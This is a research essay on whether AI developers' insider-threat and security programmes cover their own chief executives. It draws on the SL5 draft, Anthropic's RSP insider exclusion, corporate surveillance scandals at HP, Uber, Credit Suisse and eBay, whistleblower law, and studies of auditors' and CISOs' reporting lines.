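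The company would also decide which models need this level of protection. A chief executive who could not enter a Red Zone alone might instead argue that a model did not belong there. The chief security officer or site security manager would certify the company's facilities, without a government inspector. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides "meaningful security assurance".

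The executives these rules would bind have had some influence on them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, one of the project's two groups of participants includes decision-makers from AI companies. The draft thanks Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, whom it lists as Anthropic's deputy CISO, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement. Nothing suggests that any of them weakened the rules. The draft is mainly about foreign states, which probably explains why it says so little about executives.

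*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that AI companies create internal systems resembling government clearances and employ facility security officers, as defence contractors do. Somebody would then have to decide whether the chief executive qualified for a clearance, and a security officer whom the chief executive could dismiss would find it hard to refuse.

The table compares the frameworks that deal with the programme's leadership. A dash means the framework's text on insider-threat programmes does not settle the question.

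| Framework | Who appoints the programme's head | Who receives its findings | If the findings concern that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | The agency's head | The agency's head, in an annual report | Staff can refer the case to an inspector general or law enforcement |
| Cleared contractors | The senior management official | Management, and the overseeing agency for adverse information about cleared staff | The agency should still receive them |
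| NIST's PM-12 | The agency's head | — | — |
| SL5 draft | As in PM-12 | — | — |

### What developers say they can stop

Anthropic's policy shows how a company's defences can fail to cover its chief executive even if nobody decided to trust chief executives. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, quotes an earlier version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That version listed "internal employees" among the attackers whom its AI Safety Level 3 security standard should stop from stealing model weights, but put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

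Until May 2025, according to Anthropic, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company then extended it to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them, and activated the standard for the first time eight days later.

The policy defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them. A chief executive who could request temporary access would therefore count as a sophisticated insider and fall outside the standard.

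Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion was the limits of its security, not trust in these insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's Risk Report of February 2026, in which Anthropic said that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The exclusion means only that Anthropic did not claim its controls would be enough. It had already described one such control, which requires a second person's approval for access to weights.

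The Risk Report came out in the same month that Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy, so the rewrite did not remove the exclusion. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and the position on insiders may have changed since February. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which a trustee could use to ask whether the company's defences would hold against its own executives.

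Other developers' public statements are less specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external", which in principle includes executives. But Nevo complained that the framework contained no commitment to concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He also pointed out that Google DeepMind planned to protect similarly dangerous models only to RAND's second security level, under a version of its framework that it replaced in September 2025.

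*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an unnamed laboratory with many of the recommended controls, including limits on how fast data can leave employees' devices and a requirement that several people approve access to the most sensitive assets. The laboratory's defences are meant to stop "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders". If that is typical, developers expect their defences to stop employees with little access but know they may not stop those with extensive access.

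### Telling a regulator about insiders

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report regularly on the risks of the models they use internally, and treat insiders as a separate threat in those reports. For each threat, the company would discuss means, motive and opportunity. In a strong report on insiders, the company might argue that an internal model adds little to what a criminal could do with public models, that the company vets its staff well, and that its controls would catch misuse.

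The proposal describes insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access, which normally includes a chief executive. But some of the evidence it suggests would reveal little about a chief executive. Background checks before hiring, for example, would miss founders, because nobody hired them. The report would also give the number of people who can use models with reduced safety filters, but a regulator who learned that the number was 40 would not know whether the chief executive was among them, or whether the company logged the chief executive's sessions. A line listing every exception for a senior person would be more useful and take almost no effort to add.

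They also suggest that companies report violations of security rules "whether or not malicious intent was established". A security officer could then record that an executive had switched off a log without having to accuse the executive of anything.

The findings on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of a company's defences could help a malicious employee get round them. But the company would write the annex, and its chief executive could presumably read it. So despite the confidentiality, a malicious chief executive could use the annex to find gaps in the company's defences, and would be better placed than anyone else to exploit them.

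### Reasons to trust leaders

A company has sensible reasons to let its most senior person control the programme. It has few leaders and many employees, so the next spy or thief is more likely to be an employee. Directors, investors and journalists also watch a chief executive far more closely than they watch an engineer. Leaders can be sued or prosecuted, and they often own shares that would lose much of their value in a scandal.

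A company that appoints someone to watch its chief executive has to trust that person instead, and the careers of Bennett and Hoover show the risk of doing so. An insider-threat programme without a powerful sponsor may also never get the records it needs.

But having few leaders also makes them easy to monitor, since adding ten executives to a programme that already covers several thousand people takes very little extra work. Outsiders scrutinise a chief executive's speeches, deals and financial results, but not what the chief executive types into a model. Legal accountability depends on evidence, which unlogged sessions are designed not to leave.

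The best of these arguments is that a company has to trust somebody. That is a good reason for the chief executive to sponsor the programme and settle its budget disputes, but not to receive its findings about their own conduct. A company could send those findings to a board committee and leave the rest of the programme as it is. California's SB 53 already allows something similar for anonymous reports of danger, which a company need not share with an officer accused in them.

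### Fraud by rank

Fraud is one of the few kinds of insider harm for which figures are available by rank. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 1,921 cases of people defrauding their own organisations for its 2024 report, *Occupational Fraud*. Owners and executives committed 19 per cent of the frauds, managers 41 per cent and other employees 37 per cent. The median loss was $500,000 for frauds by owners and executives, $184,000 for those by managers and $60,000 for those by other employees.

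A fifth of the cases is a lot for such a small group. If, for illustration, owners and executives made up 5 per cent of the workforce, their share of the frauds would be nearly four times their share of the staff. A 2012 CERT study of 67 insider frauds in the American financial sector found that managers' frauds lasted longer and did more damage than their subordinates'.

These figures come from a survey of the association's own members, so the cases are not a random sample. Small thefts by junior staff may never reach a professional investigator, which would exaggerate the executives' share. But an executive may be able to prevent an investigation from starting, which would hide some of the worst cases. The data also include owners of small businesses, whose position differs from that of a chief executive with a board and thousands of employees.

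Executives may cause larger losses because they control more money, even if they are no less honest than anyone else. This fits Forethought's argument about executives' permissions.

Fraud is still a weak guide to whether a leader would use AI to seize power. A person who steals from an employer usually wants money, often takes it over many months and leaves traces in the accounts. Someone who misused a model to outmanoeuvre a board might need only one evening, and might believe that the company would be safer in their hands. A chief executive who would never steal could still think that way. But the fraud figures do cast doubt on the idea that reaching the top proves a person can be trusted with everything below them.

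In the association's report, tips uncovered 43 per cent of the fraud cases, far more than any other method, and about half of the tips came from employees. These figures cover frauds at every rank, but tips from colleagues may matter even more when the suspect is an executive who controls the auditors' budget or the security staff. A company that wants such tips has to make sure its insider-threat programme does not treat employees who report executives as threats.

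## When security departments have been used against critics

Employees who report an executive take a risk, because the executive may be able to use the security department against them. Hewlett-Packard, Uber, Credit Suisse and eBay each used security staff, or private investigators working with them, against people who had embarrassed the company or seemed likely to harm it. Courts, regulators or a congressional committee later examined all four cases. The targets included reporters, directors, executives the company distrusted and a customer who had sued, so some were critics only in a loose sense.

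### Hewlett-Packard's hunt for a leaker

Around the start of 2005, someone on the board of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) was passing the board's discussions to reporters. Patricia Dunn, who became non-executive chair early that year, said under oath that seven of the nine directors had individually asked her to deal with the leaks. The board never voted on an investigation. Her testimony is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006). Several other witnesses at the hearing, including the general counsel and the private investigators, refused to answer questions.

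Dunn had no staff. By her account, she went to Bob Wayman, the chief financial officer and acting chief executive, because HP's legal and security departments both reported to him. He referred her to the global security manager, who referred her to a private investigator, Ron DeLia. The first investigation did not identify the leaker. After another leak in January 2006, Dunn and the new chief executive, Mark Hurd, agreed to investigate again. Dunn suggested an outside firm, but the general counsel, Ann Baskins, wanted the work done by Kevin Hunsaker, a lawyer in her department who handled ethics investigations.

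The investigators obtained private phone records by pretexting, in this case by posing as the customer. Hurd apologised to nine journalists, two employees, seven current or former directors and some of their families. Dunn was also a target, though she said she learned this only after the scandal broke. The team also carried out physical surveillance and discussed placing undercover agents in newsrooms. Posing as an invented disgruntled employee called "Jacob", it sent a reporter an e-mail with a hidden tracer, hoping she would forward it to her source. Dunn called the idea "very clever" and told the team to get Hurd's approval. Hurd approved the wording but said he did not remember hearing about a tracer. He also admitted that he had not read the draft report describing the team's methods.

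Some of HP's security staff objected. Fred Adler, a former law-enforcement officer who investigated computer misuse for the company, told Hunsaker in January 2006 that HP could not legally get a director's text-message records unless it had consent or paid the bill. In February his colleague Vince Nye questioned in an e-mail whether pretexting was legal or ethical, according to eWeek's *HP Scandal Goes to Washington*. Their manager took the matter to the company's lawyers, who said everything was legal.

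At HP, the lawyer Hunsaker was running the operation, which matters because an officer who doubts an order will often ask a lawyer. Adler said Hunsaker was also one of the two lawyers behind the assurance. The subcommittee's chairman said the only legal opinion his staff had found came from DeLia's own lawyer, and that a law clerk had written it. Dunn believed there was another memo. She said she had not understood until mid-2006 that pretexting could involve impersonation, but DeLia said he had explained it to her the year before.

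In May 2006 the board heard the findings and voted to ask George Keyworth, the director whom the investigators had identified, to resign. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest, apparently over how the board had handled the findings. Fortune's *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (2007) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) attributed his departure to this. He later complained about the investigators' methods. HP's outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, asked Baskins and Hunsaker about them and told Perkins that the process had been "well done and within legal limits". The public learned about the investigation in September, when HP explained it in an SEC filing.

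Dunn, Baskins, Hunsaker and a security manager left HP. In October 2006 California charged Dunn, Hunsaker and three private investigators with felonies, according to Datamation's *HP Not Enron, A.G. Says in Settlement Deal*. *HP Settles Charges over Board Shakeup* (2007) reports that the charges against Dunn and several others ended the next year. HP paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case, with no finding of liability, according to CRN's *HP Settles California 'Pretexting' Charges, Pays $14.5 Million*. The SEC (2007) separately charged the company with hiding the reason for Perkins's resignation.

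This case suggests that having security staff report to the board is not enough. HP's security staff worked for management, but the order came from the chair of the board. If they had worked for the board, Adler would have been appealing to the person who started the investigation. An auditor's protections would have helped him keep his job but would not have given him anyone better to tell. A formal vote might have done more, because the directors would have had to agree in writing on what the investigators could do, and the two who had not asked for an investigation could have objected.

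### Uber's intelligence unit

In December 2015, Spencer Meyer, an Uber customer, sued Travis Kalanick, then the company's chief executive, accusing him of fixing prices. The same day, Uber's general counsel asked Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, whether the company could find out more about Meyer. Sullivan, who reported to Kalanick, passed the request to his investigators, who hired a private intelligence firm.

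The firm's investigator telephoned friends and colleagues of Meyer and of his lawyer, pretending to be writing profiles of promising people in their fields. Some of them mentioned the calls to Meyer's lawyer. When he asked Kalanick's lawyers about the calls, they first denied any connection and later admitted that Uber was behind them. In July 2016 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the investigator had lied to the people he called, and barred Kalanick and Uber from using what he had learned. It was less clear whether anyone at Uber had known he would lie.

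The accusations about Uber's wider intelligence work are more dramatic but less certain. Richard Jacobs, a former member of the security department, made them in a 37-page letter that his lawyer sent to Uber in May 2017. He alleged that a secretive unit had spied on rivals, politicians, regulators and taxi groups, sometimes under false identities, and had used disappearing messages to avoid leaving evidence. The letter made Uber's lawyers aware of the allegations. The company commissioned an investigation and agreed to pay Jacobs $4.5 million and his lawyer $3 million.

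The letter became public because of an unrelated lawsuit. Waymo, Google's sister company, was suing Uber over self-driving technology, and in November 2017 federal prosecutors told the judge about the letter, so he delayed the trial. Jacobs then testified that he had reviewed the letter in about 20 minutes while on holiday, and backed away from its claim that the unit had stolen Waymo's secrets. Members of the unit denied wrongdoing and sued him for libel. His letter is much weaker evidence than Rakoff's ruling, which rests on the company's own e-mails.

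Uber's new chief lawyer told staff in late 2017 to stop any surveillance of individuals. The intelligence work does not seem to have led to any criminal charges. Sullivan lost his job that November, but the reason was his part in concealing a data breach.

### Credit Suisse's watch on its own executives

In September 2019 Iqbal Khan, the former head of wealth management at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, was about to join its rival UBS when he noticed a man following him through Zurich. He confronted the man and went to the police. Within weeks, the bank's law firm reported that the chief operating officer, Pierre-Olivier Bouée, had ordered the surveillance through the head of security. Bouée and the head of security both resigned. The firm found no sign that the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, had known.

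Credit Suisse had missed most of what had happened. FINMA's *Credit Suisse observation activities* (2021), a summary of findings by the Swiss financial regulator, counts seven surveillance operations that the bank planned between 2016 and 2019, most of which it carried out. Two targeted executive board members in Switzerland, whom Swissinfo identified as Khan and Peter Goerke, a former head of human resources. The others targeted former employees and outsiders abroad. The bank's security service was "significantly involved" in the surveillance.

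Credit Suisse had no rule against following people and no procedure for deciding when to do it. Executives mostly made these decisions informally and did not explain them. Some people involved used outside messaging services, against the bank's policy, and somebody altered an invoice to hide the cost of one observation. Several executive board members knew in August 2019 about a plan to watch an employee in Asia. FINMA also found that some of the bank's statements to the public and the regulator were incomplete or inaccurate.

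Credit Suisse said a small group of former executives had planned the five previously unacknowledged observations to protect people's physical safety, according to Finance Magnates' *Credit Suisse Spied on 7 Executives*. Security departments ordinarily do protect people, and some of the five observations may have been justified, but the bank had so few records that it would have had trouble proving it.

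Thiam resigned in February 2020, still denying he had known. FINMA reprimanded two people and opened proceedings against three others. It also ordered the bank to document any future observation and to get approval for it from both the chief executive and the chair of the board.

FINMA's rule would have required Dunn and Hurd to state in advance what they were approving in the HP investigation. That would have made it harder for either to claim later that they thought someone else was supervising the details. The rule would not have stopped the investigation, since both had agreed to it.

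### eBay and the Steiners

David and Ina Steiner publish EcommerceBytes, a newsletter about online selling, from their home in Natick, Massachusetts. In 2019 employees of the auction site eBay, led by its senior director of safety and security, James Baugh, tried to frighten them into stopping publication. The employees sent the couple threatening messages, live cockroaches and spiders, a funeral wreath, a bloody pig mask and a book about surviving the death of a spouse. They sent pornographic magazines in David Steiner's name to a neighbour. They also followed the couple and planned to put a tracking device on their car.

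It is still unclear how high in the company the order originated. After one article in the newsletter, eBay's chief executive, Devin Wenig, wrote to another executive, "If you are ever going to take her down … now is the time", according to High Times' *eBay Fined Millions for Employees Who Sent Live Spiders, Cockroaches*. Wenig has denied knowing about the harassment, and prosecutors never charged him. He may only have wanted better publicity, and Baugh may have taken the message as permission for something Wenig had not imagined. Baugh worked under a senior vice-president, Wendy Jones, according to the Steiners' 2021 lawsuit.

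eBay's lawyers appear to have learned of the campaign only when the local police, who had traced a rented car, asked the company for help. Prosecutors said that members of Baugh's team then lied to the police and to eBay's own investigators, and destroyed evidence. Seven former employees pleaded guilty. Baugh received a prison sentence of about five years. The company itself faced six criminal counts of stalking and witness tampering, and in January 2024 it agreed to pay $3 million, the maximum fine, and to accept an independent monitor for three years, according to WBUR's *Settlement reached in eBay cyberstalking case* (2024).

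The Steiners' lawsuit took much longer. They reached a tentative settlement with eBay in February 2026, but the parties could not finalize it, and the judge set a trial for January 2027, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. They settled in July. The Los Angeles Times' *EBay to pay nearly $50 million to couple stalked with cockroaches* (2026) reports that the couple will receive $48.7 million. eBay is paying $46.15 million, Wenig $2 million, Jones $500,000 and the former communications chief, Steve Wymer, $50,000. Another $7 million will go to charity, and the Steiners remain free to talk about the case.

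eBay apologised and called the employees' conduct "wrong, reprehensible". It also acknowledged an "unprofessional tone" in messages by Wenig, Jones and Wymer, and says it has since changed its leadership and strengthened its ethics training.

### What the cases have in common

In the table, a dash means that the findings and testimony discussed above do not settle the question.

| | Hewlett-Packard | Uber (the Meyer lawsuit) | Credit Suisse | eBay |
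|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | The chair of the board; the chief executive agreed to the second hunt | The general counsel asked for information | The chief operating officer, in Khan's case | The head of security, after hostile messages among executives |
| Security reported to | The chief financial officer (2005) | The chief executive | — | A senior vice-president |
| Lawyers' part | One ran the second investigation | The general counsel made the request | — | They seem to have learned afterwards |
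| What the targets suffered | Impersonation, surveillance, a fake e-mail | Lies to friends and colleagues | Surveillance | Threats, deliveries, surveillance |
| How it came out | A director resigned and complained | Friends mentioned odd calls | Khan noticed | Police traced a car |
| Consequences | Resignations; a $14.5 million settlement; charges against Dunn and several others dropped | Uber could not use the information | Resignations; two reprimands | Prison terms; a $3 million fine; a large civil settlement |

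The companies' ordinary controls did not expose the conduct in any of these cases. It came to light because the targets or their friends noticed something, or because a director quarrelled with his colleagues. HP's security staff came closest to stopping it from inside, but they gave way to a lawyer's assurance, even though Adler's unit and Hunsaker's had no common boss below the chief executive. Dividing a security department's powers, as critics of an independent service recommend, gives an employee with doubts more room to object but does not ensure that anyone heeds the objection.

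Three of the companies hired outsiders to do some of the work, which let insiders say later that they had not known the details. Decisions at Credit Suisse, and at Ford under Harry Bennett, left few written records. HP and Uber kept more records, but these were no help to anyone until a legislator or judge asked for them.

These cases cannot show whether a board oversees a security department better than management does. Where the reporting line is clear, it ran to management, and there is no comparable group of companies where it ran to the board. The cases show that this kind of misuse happens, but not how often, because they include only misuse that somebody exposed. Khan caught his pursuer, but a more careful one might have followed him unnoticed for weeks.

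### Leak hunts and monitoring at AI developers

No court or regulator appears to have found that a frontier AI developer's security staff acted against critics. Public information about security at these companies mostly concerns protecting secrets, which any business with valuable research would do.

OpenAI tightened its internal security in 2025, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). It vetted staff more closely, required fingerprint scans at sensitive laboratories and blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet by default. It also put projects in "tents", so that only people cleared for a project could see its code or discuss it. The changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. One source complained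 that "you either had everything or nothing", though access later became less rigid.

These measures fit the threat, and OpenAI's critics had demanded some of them. A year later, employees complained to Reuters that too many people could still see the code. But dividing up work in this way also prevents researchers from noticing dangers in neighbouring projects they cannot see. A developer that does this needs someone with no stake in the projects, such as an internal auditor, who can inspect all of them.

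Other developers also look for leakers and monitor staff. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had told the workers who train its chatbot to install activity-tracking software on their computers, in some cases personal ones. The company presented this as a way to manage work, and it is closer to call centre supervision than to a search for dissidents.

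The cases closest to a dispute over criticism are OpenAI's dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, over an alleged leak, and of the three safety researchers in 2026. In the 2026 case, security staff are known only to have walked Tomek Korbak out of the building, which is normal at many companies and doesn't show who decided on the dismissals or why.

### Exit agreements and subpoenas

The best-documented pressure on OpenAI's critics came from its lawyers and its terms for departing employees, and security staff are not known to have played a part. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares had been worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

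Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within days, OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their non-disparagement promises. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem. In July 2024, it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

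Threatening a critic's savings can silence them with less effort than surveillance, because the company doesn't have to find out who is talking. The threat also leaves a signed document, which eventually allowed reporters to expose OpenAI's use of this tactic.

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, according to NBC News. The subpoenas were part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns on AI policy, said that a sheriff's deputy brought one to his home while he was having dinner. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been supporting the state bill that became SB 53.

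Jason Kwon, responding for OpenAI, said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Encode said it had received no money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI concerned with the company's mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

A company in a lawsuit has a right to seek evidence, and a group that joins the dispute can expect questions. Messages about a state bill seem much less relevant to Musk's claims than information about funding. But Calvin knew about the demand, could refuse it and could ask a judge to rule on it, protections that none of HP's targets had. The subpoenas may have been heavy-handed, but they were an open legal step under a court's control, and it would be wrong to group them with the crimes at eBay.

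### Why leak prevention is hard to tell from suppression

A company usually investigates a leak before it knows why the person leaked. Its records rarely show the motive, so investigators can learn it only by identifying the person. By then, an employee who spoke to a regulator has lost their anonymity.

The motives of whoever orders the investigation are no easier to see. HP's leaks were real and harmful. Dunn testified that one of them may have moved another company's share price by as much as 8 per cent. She could have wanted both to protect shareholders and to expose a difficult colleague, and the e-mail that opened the investigation would probably have looked the same whatever her motives.

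The methods give a better clue. Adler pointed out that HP's employees had signed an agreement letting the company look at data on its own network. The trouble began when investigators sought personal phone records and targeted reporters' families. A rule confining a developer's security staff to the company's own systems and premises would have prohibited most of the conduct in all four cases. It would need exceptions, for instance when an executive receives a death threat, and someone outside the department would have to approve them.

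That rule would not protect an employee who wrote to a regulator on a company laptop. That employee's protection depends more on what investigators must do once they realise they have found such a message. The company could require them to stop reading and hand the file to someone outside the chain of command of anyone the employee accused. It also helps to know whether the investigation began with a missing document, which could lead to anyone, or with a troublesome employee. A search that starts with a particular employee will often find something, because most people have broken a confidentiality rule at some point.

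### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower law can make parts of an investigation illegal, but it protects only some disclosures. California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, forbids employers from punishing staff who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Many of the things that worry AI researchers break no law, so staff who report them may not be protected.

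SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken any rule. But it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered the same danger would have to rely on the general law.

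Federal law gives employees immunity from liability under trade-secrets laws if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. SEC rules also prohibit companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had obstructed such reporting. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

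These American laws generally do not protect someone who takes a company's secrets straight to a journalist. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the European AI Act.

The laws are clearer about punishing a whistleblower than about trying to identify one. A security team can find the person and do nothing further, and the person may never learn of it. In 2018, however, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over such an attempt. In 2016 he had told the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. They got help from an American law-enforcement agency but failed to identify the author. The regulators did not find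 that Staley had acted without integrity, and he kept his job.

Staley's case depended on rules that apply to banks but not to AI developers. An AI researcher may also want to speak to someone the laws do not mention. METR, which Korbak was dealing with, is neither a government agency nor a superior of OpenAI's staff, so California's statutes would probably give little protection to an OpenAI employee who told it more than the company allowed. A developer could provide some protection by contract, if its agreement with an evaluator listed what staff may disclose and sent disputes to a board committee before anyone lost their job.

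## Does the reporting line change what security officers do?

Giving a board committee the final decision on dismissals helps only if security officers behave differently when management can't fire them on its own. Most experiments on this question used internal auditors, whose profession already favours a reporting line to the board. The results are mixed, and one of the larger experiments found the opposite of what the profession expects.

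### Experiments with internal auditors

In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) had 172 experienced internal auditors assess fraud risk for either management or a board's audit committee. The auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee than to management, so they gave the committee lower risk assessments.

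Auditors may find a committee more frightening than a manager because they barely know its members. Or a warning to the board may embarrass managers whom the auditors have to face the next day. These explanations are guesses, but either could also apply to a security team.

Other experiments contradict this. In a 2012 doctoral experiment, practising auditors gave higher estimates of control risk when their chief reported mainly to the committee's chair than when the chief reported mainly to management. The effect on their estimates of fraud risk was weaker.

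Auditors' expectations about their next job may matter more than who receives their reports. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where future managers spend a few years before promotion. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, gave 79 experienced auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The reporting line significantly affected the auditors' risk assessments only when internal audit was a training ground. In that case, auditors who reported to management gave assessments closer to what management wanted. Auditors also recommended the investment more strongly to the committee than to management, even though management was the side that favoured it.

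*The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) tested a similar idea on auditors in the United States and India. Career auditors and future managers made comparable judgements, whether they reported to the chief financial officer or to the committee's chair, so the evidence on career prospects is also mixed. Still, a head of security who hopes to become chief operating officer has a reason to please the chief executive, even if a committee signs the contract.

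Auditors also seem to judge failings at the top less severely. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, Gramling and Schneider (2018) asked internal auditors to grade weaknesses in a company's controls. The auditors were less likely to call a weakness "material", the most serious grade, if it concerned the "tone at the top" than if it concerned a specific process. This may be the most relevant of the experiments for anyone worried about chief executives.

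A department's head can also influence its staff. Hoos, Kochetova-Kozloski and d'Arcy (2013), in *'Serving Two Masters' and the Chief Audit Executive's Communication*, found that what an audit chief emphasised in a message swayed auditors' judgements, especially when the task was ambiguous. If security staff respond the same way, protecting their head from dismissal could make the whole department firmer with executives, but only if the head wants to stand up to them.

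Outsiders have more faith in the reporting line than these results justify. James surveyed bank lending officers in *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*. They thought in-house auditors who reported to senior management were less able to protect against fraudulent accounts than auditors who reported only to the audit committee. The survey measured lenders' perceptions and did not test how auditors behave.

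The auditors in the experiments judged invented cases, so none of them risked losing their job by giving an unwelcome answer. The experiments could therefore create very little fear of dismissal, which is the main thing a protected reporting line is meant to remove.

### What boards hear from security chiefs

For *Inexpert Supervision* (2026), Lowry, Vance and Vance interviewed 20 company directors, 11 executives responsible for security and 7 consultants. Five of the directors had worked in cybersecurity management. Many security chiefs in the study briefed the board in person but worked for someone below the board, usually a chief information officer, so the study shows what happens when a board hears directly from its security chief without controlling that person's job.

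One CISO said a former boss always wanted the department's performance presented "in the best possible light". The next boss refused to show the board figures that made security spending look inefficient. In both cases, the CISO could speak to the directors, but the boss decided what they would hear.

Lowry and colleagues also asked 33 other CISOs what share of security chiefs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40 per cent. The CISOs were estimating other people's conduct, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. A protected job would remove the reason to flatter a superior, but not the officer's own wish to look good.

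Most directors without security experience doubted that CISOs filter their reports, and one compared CISOs to internal auditors. Four of the five directors with security experience considered filtering a real concern. Directors without that experience also relied on CISOs to teach them about security and tell them what a good programme looks like. One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask.

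At one company, an experienced director insisted on an independent review of its security. The CISO admitted that the company would not otherwise have had the review, or perhaps a proper way to measure its progress. The interviewees came through personal referrals rather than random sampling, and people with security expertise have a reason to say that boards need more of it. But this CISO was describing a change that had been uncomfortable for their own department.

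Boards also give security very little time. Among CISOs who met the board quarterly, 51 per cent had 15 to 30 minutes each time and a quarter had less, according to IT Brew's *CISOs are meeting with board leaders but are they being heard* (2026). Even 30 minutes a quarter adds up to only two hours a year, which leaves little time to explain why a request from the chief executive is dangerous. IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which only 30 per cent of boards called their relationship with the CISO strong and collaborative.

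### Why a well-run company may report more breaches

Researchers have mostly studied whether breaches are rarer at companies with a board committee on technology. They have paid less attention to the related question of whether companies suffer fewer breaches when the head of security answers to the board.

*Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) uses data on large American companies from 2005 to 2013. Of its 9,633 observations, one per company per year, 127 had a reported breach. Adjusted for size and other differences, the odds of a reported breach were nearly three times as high in companies with a technology committee as in those without one.

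Haislip and colleagues interpret this as a success, because a committee may help a company detect and report breaches that others miss. Suppose two companies each suffer ten breaches. If one finds and reports eight and the other only three, the more careful company will look almost three times as bad in a database of reported breaches.

This is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. The authors concede that companies with committees may simply suffer more breaches. Only about five of the observations had both a committee and a breach, so two or three more or fewer such cases could have changed the result substantially.

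The same paper found fewer reported breaches at companies whose chief financial officer had an information technology background, and it interpreted this as better prevention. If more reported breaches can mean better detection and fewer can mean better prevention, almost any result would make an arrangement look good. The three researchers later extended their data to 2017, and *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (2021) found fewer breaches at companies whose chief executive had such a background, although the 2017 paper had found more.

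Breaches can also lead companies to change how they oversee security. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises research showing that companies are more likely to add technology oversight to their audit committee's charter after a breach. Some also hire their first CISO then. An independent security chief may therefore be a sign that a company has already had a serious breach.

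Frank tried to address this problem in her doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, using 70,606 yearly observations from 2004 to 2021, including 1,080 breaches. At first, most of the committees and kinds of expertise she studied were associated with more breaches. When she compared each company mainly with itself at other times, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer. This is somewhat encouraging, but if a company forms a committee after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably be better anyway.

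None of these studies measured who could dismiss the head of security. When the retailer Target announced in 2014 that its new CISO would report to the chief information officer, one expert insisted that the reporting line had no correlation with security, and another replied that there were data to the contrary. The question remains largely unsettled. In *From Oversight to Resilience*, Varghese and Bui (2026) are using American companies' annual reports to compare the independence of CISOs with how well companies respond to incidents, but they have not published results. Both measures come from what companies write about themselves, so skilful legal drafting might raise a company's score on both, though they also plan to look at what happened after breaches.

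### Peiter Zatko at Twitter

Individual cases show more about motives. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive, hired Peiter Zatko to lead security in November 2020, a few months after hackers took over the accounts of politicians and celebrities. Zatko reported to Dorsey. Dorsey's successor, Parag Agrawal, dismissed Zatko in January 2022.

Zatko then complained to several federal agencies, including the FTC, which already had Twitter under an order. He alleged that executives had told him to brief the board orally instead of giving it a detailed written account, and had wanted him to present selective data that overstated the company's progress. He also alleged that they had an outside consultant's report altered to hide the extent of the problems. Twitter said it had fired him for poor leadership and performance, and called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies.

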